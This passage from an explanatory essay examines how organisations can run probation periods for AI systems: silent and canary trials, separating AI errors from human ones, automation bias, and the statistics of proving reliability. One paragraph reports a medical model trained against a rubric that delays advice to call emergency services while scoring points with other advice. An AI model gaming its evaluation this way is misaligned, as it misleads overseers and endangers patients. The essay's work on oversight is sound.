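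Drug trials also often end without a clear decision on the drug. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* followed 261 American trials that began between 2007 and 2017. Regulators had approved 27 of the drugs and developers had withdrawn seven. The other 227 were still in development or their status was unknown. *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* found that 36% of 1,618 vaccine trials led to a documented next stage. Many candidates therefore stall even in the field with the most formal phases. A stalled drug does little harm because nobody outside a trial is taking it, but an AI system whose probation stalls may stay in use.

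### AI tools in hospitals

Hospitals have put some AI tools through a similar sequence: tests on past data, then a silent trial, then a trial in which staff use the output. The kidney-scan model from Toronto is the clearest example of a tool that did well on past data but failed on live cases, performing no better than chance in its first silent trial. After Kwong and colleagues repaired it, it caught at least 97% of obstructed kidneys in a second silent trial. But it correctly cleared only about half of the unobstructed kidneys, which limits how many infants it could spare from further tests.

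A newer system went through all three steps. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that reads doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 past notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Over three months of silent use on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the notes and in the mix of patients, although the silent trial also differed from the first test by counting how well the system recorded causes and certainty.

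They then ran a randomised study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's help. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and staff were somewhat more likely to get every label right but no better at grading how severe a side effect was. They also agreed with each other much more often with the AI's help, but this is weak evidence of quality, because people who start from the same draft tend to agree even when it is wrong. The study used only 20 notes, so rare kinds of error had little chance to appear.

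Past data can also make a new tool look worse than it is. In *Development of a machine learning model*, researchers at a British hospital trust compared an AI forecast of demand for intensive care beds with the hospital's existing planning method. The existing method seemed better on past records, but the AI did better on live ones. Staff had filled in some of the past records late, so those records contained information that was not available at the time of the forecast.

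Many hospitals have skipped these steps. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at one large academic centre evaluated the model independently, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and still raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. A silent trial at a single hospital could have revealed both problems before any clinician relied on the model.

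Published trials of medical AI look much more encouraging. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 trials met their main goal. But most of these trials took place at a single centre, and teams rarely run a trial of a tool that has already disappointed them. Few tools reach a trial. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study that found registered prospective trials for only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

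Silent trials also lack an agreed standard, as Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) points out. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose four phases with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and say that a successful silent trial does not by itself justify live use. They have not yet tried the scheme on patients.

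### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug sold today is chemically the same as the one tested in its trial, but an AI system's performance can decline even if nobody changes the system. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation, excluding any that engineers had retrained or adjusted. All four drifted away from their tested performance. The first sign was usually that their risk estimates no longer matched how often patients fell ill. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. This single-author study covers four anonymous systems in one organisation, so it can't establish how common the problem is. Still, a hospital's records can change during a probation period even if the model that uses them is kept fixed.

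Sometimes the cases change as well. In *From prediction to practice*, a model that predicts missed MRI appointments ran silently for 13 months, and its score fell from 0.65 to 0.61. Its most useful predictor had been the lack of a stated reason for the appointment. Appointments without one became less than half as common because staff recorded reasons more often.

Canary tests avoid some of this trouble because both versions run at the same time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) describes a case in which running them together isn't enough. If engineers retrain a model because its data have shifted, they compare the old and new versions while the data may still be shifting. The new version may have learned from a temporary disturbance and look better only until the disturbance ends.

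In most drug trials, one patient's treatment does not affect other patients, although vaccines are an exception. Software users share databases, networks and other services, and Google warns that a bad canary, the new version given to a small share of users, can slow down the old version too. Both versions then get worse together, so a comparison between them shows no problem. Engineers should therefore also set fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate, that apply regardless of how the other version performs. *FIRE* (2026) explains that even a test on copied traffic can interfere with real users, because the copied requests may reach services that are also handling live ones. When services are shared in this way, the proportion of users exposed can be far higher than the 1% that the engineers chose.

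Other faults depend on scale. Suppose an AI assistant sends patients to whichever clinic has the shortest queue. This works well when it directs 1% of patients, but when it directs all of them, it overcrowds one clinic after another, even though each recommendation was reasonable when the assistant made it. Intermediate stages help detect this, provided that somebody monitors the queues as well as the assistant's accuracy. Very rare faults are even harder to detect, which is why drug regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

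The safest cases to start with are often the least informative. Suppose that 5% of cases are difficult in the earlier example of a service handling 10,000 cases an hour. The new version gets 38% of the difficult cases and 0.1% of the rest wrong, or about 2% overall. If engineers gave it a random 1% of cases, they would see about 48 failures in the first day. If they gave it the same number of easy cases instead, they would see two or three, conclude that the system was excellent, and face about 200 failures an hour after the full launch.

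Prior review lets an organisation include difficult cases from the start without letting every mistake reach someone. In phase one of its pilot, for example, Utah could have required a minimum number of requests for the riskiest drugs, while a doctor still reviewed the system's decisions before they reached the pharmacy.

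## Keeping the AI's results separate

A small first stage reveals a fault only if somebody can tell which failures the new system caused. The case for probation therefore has a second premise, that an organisation can attribute each result to the AI or to someone else. This is easy with two versions of a web service, because each request goes to one version or the other. It is much harder when a clerk edits an AI system's draft.

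In Google's worked example, a new version of a service fails 20% of the requests it receives, but it receives only 5% of the traffic. It adds one percentage point to the error rate of the whole service (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01), which an engineer could easily attribute to another cause. Splitting the error rate by version makes it clear that the new version fails far more often than the old one, which hardly fails at all.

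The measurement period also has to match the trial. If engineers judge a 30-minute trial by errors per hour, the figure includes errors from before the trial began, and they may blame the new version for an earlier incident. A pension office would make the same mistake if it counted complaints by the month they arrived, since many complaints in the AI system's first weeks would concern letters that clerks had written. The office should log each complaint against the letter that caused it.

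### Choosing a control group

Comparing results from before and after the change is the simplest method, but Google considers it risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. For example, a team that replaces its software on a Monday may end up comparing weekend users with weekday users.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review. The average developer went from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But developers who took up AI showed a gain of only about 1.5 times when compared with colleagues in the same months whose AI use had not changed. The rest of the increase occurred across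 all the developers at the same time. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through better models that they all used, so the true effect could lie anywhere between the two figures.

A control group that runs at the same time as the new system removes much of this uncertainty. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a tool for automating software releases, advises engineers to start a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the new one, on the same number of machines and with the same amount and type of traffic. It advises against using the machines already in service as the control, because they have stored frequently used data in fast memory and could make a sound new version look slow.

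The pension office's equivalent is its random batch of clerks' replies from the same weeks. Checking all 950 of the clerks' replies would give a more precise figure, but nobody is likely to check 950 letters as carefully as 50.

### When the new system affects the control group

Besides slowing down shared services, a new version can affect the control group through the users. Google describes a user whose first request goes to the new version and second to the old one. The new version's answer may change what the user asks next, and so change how the old version behaves. In the pension office, a confusing letter from the system might prompt a second enquiry that a clerk has to sort out. This makes the clerks' work harder and puts some of the system's failures in their record. The office can avoid this by assigning people rather than letters to each group, so that the same group handles all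 of a pensioner's correspondence.

Reviewing drafts also leaves the clerks less time for their own letters. If they rush those letters and make more mistakes, the system looks better by comparison. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

Sometimes the control group starts using AI too. After the company set its target, automated reviewers checked 82% of pull requests, whether or not the author had used AI that month. So comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't can't measure how the automated reviewers affected output.

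Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) had a similar problem in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Many developers with no visible AI use might have been using it privately, so the researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. This made hidden AI use in the control group less likely, but meant comparing developers from different years. They tested the method by applying it to coding tools without AI. An organisation running its own probation period can set up a control group more easily, because it decides who gets the system from the start.

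### When the AI gets the easy cases

Starting a new system on easy cases can hide its faults, and it can also make the system look better than the people it is supposed to match. Suppose the pension office sends most simple letters to the system and leaves most disputed claims to the clerks:

| | System: letters | System: errors | Clerks: letters | Clerks: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple letters | 500 | 10 (2%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |
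| Disputed claims | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All letters | 600 | 30 (5%) | 600 | 42 (7%) |

The system makes errors twice as often as the clerks on both kinds of letter, yet its overall error rate is lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the system had handled the clerks' mix of letters and its error rates had stayed the same, it would have got 84 wrong, or 14%.

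Random assignment prevents the problem. If the office can't assign letters randomly, it can compare results on the same type of letter, as in the first two rows, or recalculate both rates for the same mix of letters. Both methods correct only for recorded differences. If clerks keep the hardest disputed claims for themselves and nobody records this, the comparison in the second row is also unfair to them.

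*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers open-source projects from 224 organisations, reports a gap in review rates that depends on how the figures are grouped. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, while the rate for those with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from differences between contributors rather than from people letting AI work through unreviewed. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. It later fell below 30%, so their earlier habits explain only part of the pattern.

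People who adopt AI early may also differ from those who don't. In He and colleagues' study, early adopters were already producing far more pull requests than other developers before they had the tools, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect.

AI can also change the human results it is compared with. In breast screening, for example, an AI system can sort scans by risk before radiologists see them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. Their results would then not be comparable with benchmarks from ordinary screening, even if their skill had not changed.

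### A record for each task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do the company's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human intervention an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and an estimated 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models.

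A combined success rate would be a poor measure of performance on either task. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both tasks, the combined rate would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to 80% of the work, the rate would rise to 68%, although the agents had not improved at either task.

A similar effect may influence OpenAI's figures over time. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the increase can't be attributed to ability alone. It could overstate the improvement if researchers had learned which tasks suit agents, or understate it if they had started delegating harder ones.

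An organisation should keep a separate record for each kind of task and lift restrictions on one task at a time. If most of an agent's successes came from monitoring, a good overall average is no reason to let it write serving code alone.

### Whose error is it?

Splitting the cases does not settle who made an error when a person and an AI system both worked on the same one. Suppose the AI system drafts 600 letters and gets 48 wrong, or 8%. A clerk reads them all, corrects 36 of the errors, misses 12, and introduces a mistake into six letters that had been right. The office sends out 18 wrong letters, or 3%. How many of them count against the system depends on the rule:

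| The letter belongs to | Wrong letters charged to the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever wrote the first draft | 18 | Charges the system with the clerk's six mistakes, and hides the 36 errors the clerk corrected |
| Whoever approved the letter | 0 | The system can never fail |
| Whoever wrote most of the final text | Anywhere from 0 to 18 | The size of an edit says little about its importance |

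Labelling each letter by who approved it makes sense for accountability, since the pensioner needs a person to complain to, but it makes the separate record useless as evidence about the system. Counting edits can also attribute errors to the wrong source. If a clerk changes one digit and makes a correct payment date wrong, the letter still counts as the system's. If the clerk rewrites a whole letter for tone but leaves the system's wrong date in place, it counts as the clerk's.

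The office can avoid all three rules by keeping both the draft and the letter it sent. It can then log who introduced each error and who missed it. In this example, the log would show that the system gets 8% of drafts wrong, and that the clerk catches three-quarters of those errors but introduces errors into about 1% of the correct drafts.

The right figure to use depends on what the office plans to do next. If clerks will keep reading every draft, the office should compare the 3% error rate after review with the error rate of clerks working alone. If clerks will read only a sample, the 8% rate before review is a better estimate of errors in the unchecked letters. A manager who sees only the 3% might end the review that keeps errors that low.

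Even with a good log, people will sometimes disagree about whether to count an error against the system. If a clerk attaches the wrong file and the system uses it accurately, the draft is wrong, but the system may have done its job. The office needs a separate category for faulty inputs, and somebody has to decide which errors belong in it.

It can also be hard to trace an error to the work that caused it. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests with an AI label were almost seven percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. That figure counts the changes that did the undoing without tracing whose work they undid, so it doesn't show that developers rarely had to undo AI-labelled code. The study also found that in the two weeks after making an AI-labelled change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the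 same project than a new feature. But the researchers had no file-level data to connect a fix with the change that needed it.

### Agreement and correctness

Many organisations record the agreement rate instead of errors, because a reviewer can approve or reject an answer faster than an auditor can establish whether it is correct. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy. A wrong answer counts as an agreement if the system and the reviewer both rely on the same out-of-date leaflet, and a correct one counts as a disagreement if the reviewer misremembers a rule.

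The agreement rate also depends on which people the AI is compared with. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models and people sorted the same texts into categories. The models generally agreed more with the majority verdict of three people than with those people individually, although the models' answers were the same in both comparisons. The higher rate does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, since a majority can outvote a defensible minority reading. Utah's pilot likewise produced two agreement rates, 91% and 97%, for the same set of AI decisions.

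Reviewers who see the AI's answer before forming their own tend to move towards it, which inflates agreement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

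Suppose an AI system on probation gets 100 cases wrong. Reviewers who judged those cases alone and got 80 right would expose 80 of the errors. If seeing the AI's answer first cut that to 20, most of the other 60 would probably be recorded as agreements, and the system's record would look better because the reviewers had made more mistakes. The experiment used a simulated product with a high error rate, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. But it began with a run of good answers that led reviewers to trust the system, and the same can easily happen during a probation period.

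Experience can protect reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of readings as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. Each group had only 30 such readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

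In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants made their own estimate and then revised it after seeing the AI's. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and they gave its advice more weight when they were short of time. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's answer therefore helps only if the office records that first answer and doesn't let them replace it.

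In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. The researchers turned each group's majority verdicts into an answer key and scored the model against it. The model scored significantly higher when the people whose labels produced the key had seen its suggestions.

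Carelessness does not seem to explain this. The people with suggestions were no faster than the others, and about as many of them passed the basic comprehension questions. They also felt more confident. The task was subjective and the models are now old, so the result may not apply to a pension payment with one right answer. It still shows that a human check can raise an AI system's score without any change in the system.

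The pension office could measure the problem by having a clerk answer ten of the system's 50 letters each week without seeing the drafts. A second person, who does not know which answer came from the system, would then check both answers against the rules. This would give error rates for the system and the clerk on the same letters, and the clerk's normal reviews could continue on the other 40.

The second person has to check cases where the two answers match as well as those where they differ. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this for medical systems whose output an AI judge evaluates, because both sides may have made the same error. It also recommends random checks of cases that the judge did not flag, since the judge cannot refer failures it does not detect. Auditors, it says, should not see the judge's verdict.

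### Labels in practice

English Wikipedia has long kept automated edits apart from human ones. Someone who wants to run a bot, a program that edits pages automatically, normally has to give it its own account. Volunteers review each request to run a bot and usually allow a short trial, limited to a set number of edits or days, so that people can inspect the results. An approved bot can then receive a "bot flag", which lets editors hide its edits from their lists of recent changes. This reduces everyday scrutiny after the trial, but the separate account keeps a full record, so editors can still find all the bot's edits if it goes wrong a year later.

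Labels on AI-assisted code are less consistent. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 GitHub projects, explains that coding agents tend to leave explicit traces, such as a co-author credit, while earlier code-completion tools tended to leave fewer. From the agents' traces, the study estimates that 16% to 23% of projects had adopted agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period, and treats that figure as a minimum.

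Researchers can also try to detect AI-written code after the fact. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes a classifier trained to recognise such code and applied to more than 80 million contributions to Python projects. This method can reveal broad trends, but it is a poor basis for a probation record because any errors would attribute AI work to people or people's work to the AI. An organisation that controls its own tools can simply log their use instead.

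Missing labels shrink the AI system's record and distort the clerks' record. Suppose clerks get 2% of letters wrong and the AI system gets 10% wrong. If 100 of the system's letters lose their label and are counted with 400 from clerks, the clerks' apparent error rate rises to 3.6%. This makes the system look better by comparison, although neither error rate has actually changed. If staff are more likely to leave the label off poor work, the system's recorded error rate will also be too low.

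He and colleagues were wary of their company's AI label because they did not know how staff or software attached it, and it might miss or misattribute AI help. They based their main estimates on the tools' activity logs instead. The label also became less useful as AI spread. By the end of the study it was on about 90% of pull requests, and the unlabelled tenth was no longer representative of the company's work. Unless an organisation deliberately keeps a group from using it, a successful system can spread until no useful control group is left.

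### How the measure changes the verdict

A clean split still leaves the choice of what to count. Demirer and colleagues estimated how much developers' output grew after they had adopted three generations of AI tools, from line completion to agents that work alone:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
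| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

AI led to a useful increase in releases but a much larger increase in lines of code, so a manager who counted only lines of code would overestimate its effect on the business. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and prepare releases. They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

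The company studied by He and colleagues could likewise describe the same period as a success or a problem. It had doubled its pull requests, and the share that were reverts had fallen slightly. But the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures could miss defects that surface slowly. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it did not reflect the drop in human review.

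The danger grows when developers train a system on the same measure used to evaluate it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes a medical model trained against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include. Judges who used rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without rubrics rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In another study, a model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding other advice.

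Combining several measures into one score can also hide a failure. Spinnaker's release tool puts measures into groups, and a group can pass even if one of its measures fails. Its guide therefore advises engineers to mark critical measures, such as error rates, so that the release stops if any one of them fails. The pension office should treat wrong payments as critical in the same way, so that good scores for speed and friendliness can't offset them.

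### The costs of separation

An AI label can change how people treat the work. In He and colleagues' study, labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than similar work by the same author in the same month. They attracted about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, and reviewers accepted them about as often. The delay could reflect prejudice, sensible caution or extra complexity that the researchers could not measure, but they think the most likely cause is a shortage of reviewers' time. But Schroeder and colleagues found no notable difference in how helpful participants rated suggestions, whether or not they were told the suggestions came from AI.

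Closer attention to labelled work can distort the record even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose the AI system and the clerks both get 5% of letters wrong, but checkers find nine in ten of the system's errors and only six in ten of the clerks'. The recorded error rates will be 4.5% for the system and 3% for the clerks. To prevent this, the office can keep the label in its database but hide it from the checkers. Hiding the label works less well if checkers can recognise the system's style.

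Staff may also stop labelling their AI-assisted work if they expect the label to cause delays or invite criticism. Automatic logging makes it harder to hide use of the system, but it records only that someone used the system, not how much the system contributed to the result.

Keeping the extra records also takes time. For each letter, the pension office has to store the draft, the final version, the type of case, the software version and the reviewer's first opinion. Clerks have to answer some letters twice, and somebody has to compare the answers. A small office could reasonably do the full comparison on a random sample and keep only the drafts and final letters for the rest.

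Dividing the records into more categories also leaves fewer cases in each. If the office's 600 letters fall evenly into six types, there are 100 of each. A system that gets 2% of them wrong would make about two errors per type, and some types might show none by chance.

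## How much evidence establishes reliability

The third premise in the case for probation is that an organisation will accumulate enough cases of each type to support a claim of reliability. The number needed depends mainly on how rare a failure the organisation wants to rule out. A few hundred letters can show that a system seldom gets a pension wrong, but no practical probation period is long enough for its results alone to show that a system will almost never cause a disaster.

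### The rule of three

Suppose the pension office checks n of the system's letters and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, each letter has a 1 − p chance of being right, and n independent letters have a (1 − p)^n chance of all being right. By convention, statisticians dismiss any error rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the results, is therefore the solution of

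(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table's last column applies each bound to the office's full workload of 1,000 letters a week.

| Letters checked, no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong letters a week still possible at full workload |
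|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2 or 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten weeks |

Utah's first phase covers 250 patients, and its first two phases together cover 1,250. If each patient made one request and the system made no errors, its true error rate could still be 1.2% after the first phase and 0.24% after the second.

Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 letters handled without an error, or more than 11 years at 50 a week. The office could run the system on old letters and finish in a day, but someone would have to check the answers, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

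The 95% means that a system with a 1.2% error rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through 250 letters without a mistake. It does not mean a 95% probability that this system's error rate is below 1.2%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes these two notions of confidence as radically different. The second depends on a prior, a view of the system's likely error rate held before the results came in.

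The rule also assumes that the checkers find every error. If they find only three in four, the bound rises to 4/n, which for 600 letters is about 0.7% instead of 0.5%.

### Records with some errors

Most systems make some mistakes during probation. The same reasoning still works, except that the office now looks for the error rate at which so few mistakes would occur only 5% of the time. The 3 in the rule of three becomes a larger number:

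| Errors found | Upper bound | After 250 cases | After 1,250 cases | Cases needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 0.24% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 0.38% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 0.50% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 4.2% | 0.84% | 105,000 |

An exit rule that requires a perfect record will reject many good systems. Suppose the office wants to rule out an error rate above 0.5%, and the system's true rate is 0.1%. The system has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 600 letters and failing. If the office checks 950 letters and allows one mistake, the upper bound stays at 0.5% but the chance of failing drops to 25%. With 1,260 letters and two mistakes allowed, it drops to 13%.

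The office has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it plans for 600 letters and extends the trial whenever the system makes a mistake, the system gets several chances to pass and the 95% figure no longer holds.

### Showing that the AI is no worse than people

The office may only want the system to match its clerks, rather than reach a particular error rate. Its exit rule was that, after 600 letters, the system's drafts contain no more errors than the clerks' replies. If the office checks 600 letters from each and both have a true error rate of 2%, the result depends on luck, and the system passes only a little over half the time. A system with a true error rate of 3% passes about 15% of the time against the same clerks.

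Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. They set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, and then check whether the results rule out anything worse. Suppose an AI system makes 14 errors in 600 letters and clerks make 12 in the same number. The system's error rate is 0.3 percentage points higher, and the 95% upper bound on the true difference is about 1.7 points. The system would pass with a margin of two points but fail with a margin of one.

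The number of letters needed from each group is roughly

n = 6.2 × [a(1 − a) + c(1 − c)] / (c + m − a)²

where a is the system's true error rate, c is the clerks' and m is the margin. The 6.2 gives a system with error rate a an 80% chance of passing, while a system that is worse by the full margin has only a 5% chance. If the clerks get 2% of letters wrong, the office needs approximately these numbers:

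| System's true error rate | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 460 | 810 |
| 2% | 600 | 2,400 | 9,700 |
| 3% | 3,000 | Should fail | Should fail |

A normal probation period is long enough to show that a system is clearly better than the clerks, but showing that it merely equals them, with a one-point margin, takes 2,400 letters, or 48 weeks at 50 a week.

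Statistics can't determine what margin the office should choose. When the clerks' error rate is 2%, a margin of two percentage points allows the system to make twice as many mistakes, which is hard to defend if wrong letters cost pensioners money. The office should also keep comparing new versions with the clerks' original standard. If it compares each version only with the one before, five versions in a row could each pass while being slightly worse than the last.

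### Checking every week

Managers naturally look at results as they come in. This is safe if they only use them to stop a bad system early, but misleading if they promote the system at the first good result.

Suppose the system gets 2% of letters wrong and the manager will promote it if its recorded error rate is 1% or lower. If she checks once, after 12 weeks and 600 letters, it has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If she checks the running total every Friday and promotes the system the first time the total meets the target, the chance rises to about 55%. Most of these lucky passes come on the first Friday, because the first 50 letters have a 36% chance of containing no errors.

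*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran the statistical tests in the company's canary tool to catch faults sooner, although the tests were valid only if run once. Statisticians call this "peeking". Each extra look is another chance for random variation to produce a false alarm.

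A crude correction is to divide the permitted 5% risk among the planned checks. With 12 checks, each gets about 0.4%, and the upper bound from 600 clean letters rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. Netflix uses a more flexible method, a confidence sequence. An ordinary confidence interval gives a range for the true value at one moment chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a range at every moment, each wide enough that, at the stated confidence, all of them contain the true value. Developers can therefore check after each new result and stop whenever they like.

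The method also compares more than averages. Netflix, for example, measures the delay before a video starts. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged but make the longest delays worse, mostly for people with slow connections who were already waiting longest. The pension office has a similar reason to look at its largest payment errors as well as the average.

Netflix's tests mainly guard against blaming a sound release for a fault it does not have. In a probation period, the more dangerous mistake is promoting a bad system, and failing to find a fault is not enough to prevent it because a small trial can easily miss one. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule, which ends the trial once the data show that any remaining difference is too small to matter. An exit rule for an AI system needs the same kind of evidence. Their rule also gives developers a maximum number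 of cases in advance, so that a trial of a sound version does not run forever.

### Failures too rare to count

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures says about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, the chance of running for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

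t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So after 600 clean letters, the office has only even odds that the next 600 will be clean too. At full workload, it would get through those 600 in three working days.

The formula requires impractically long tests when a failure could kill people. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion flying hours, and an observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds to another billion. Prior knowledge helps, but it has to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers who run a system for 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that it will probably last a million hours only if they more or less believed this before they began.

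In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies running continuously, testers would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate.

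Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed six bugs from a program. They estimated that reaching the required reliability would have meant removing 23, and that finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure after the 40th failure, and about 70 times after the 130th.

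A supplier's good reputation is limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that chance is six in seven, even if the new product is similar to the old ones.

Cars fail more often than airliners, but the numbers are still large. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves against American drivers:

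| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without one, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show that a car with a 20% lower rate is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row applies the rule of three again. The third is the distance at which a car that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and more than 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Larger commercial fleets such as Waymo's cover the distance much faster, but they do it while carrying passengers.

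Kalra and Paddock note that a non-inferiority test could reduce the test distance if the cars are expected to be safer than human drivers. By their formula, showing that a car with 20% fewer deaths is at most 20% worse than human drivers would take about 2.8 billion miles, a quarter as far. They also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the drivers of 1994 would have been well below the human standard by 2013.

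Counting milder events is quicker, as the last column of the table shows. An AI office assistant's small errors will likewise produce useful figures long before its first disaster, but an organisation that relies on those figures needs evidence that small errors and disasters have the same causes. A system could become more polite and accurate every month and still have a fault that deletes a database once in 100,000 cases.

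### Increasing exposure in steps

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) accepts these limits and sets a smaller goal. The operator asks whether the system will probably get through the next period of operation without a mishap, rather than trying to prove it safe for its whole lifetime. If it does, the longer record supports a longer period next time.

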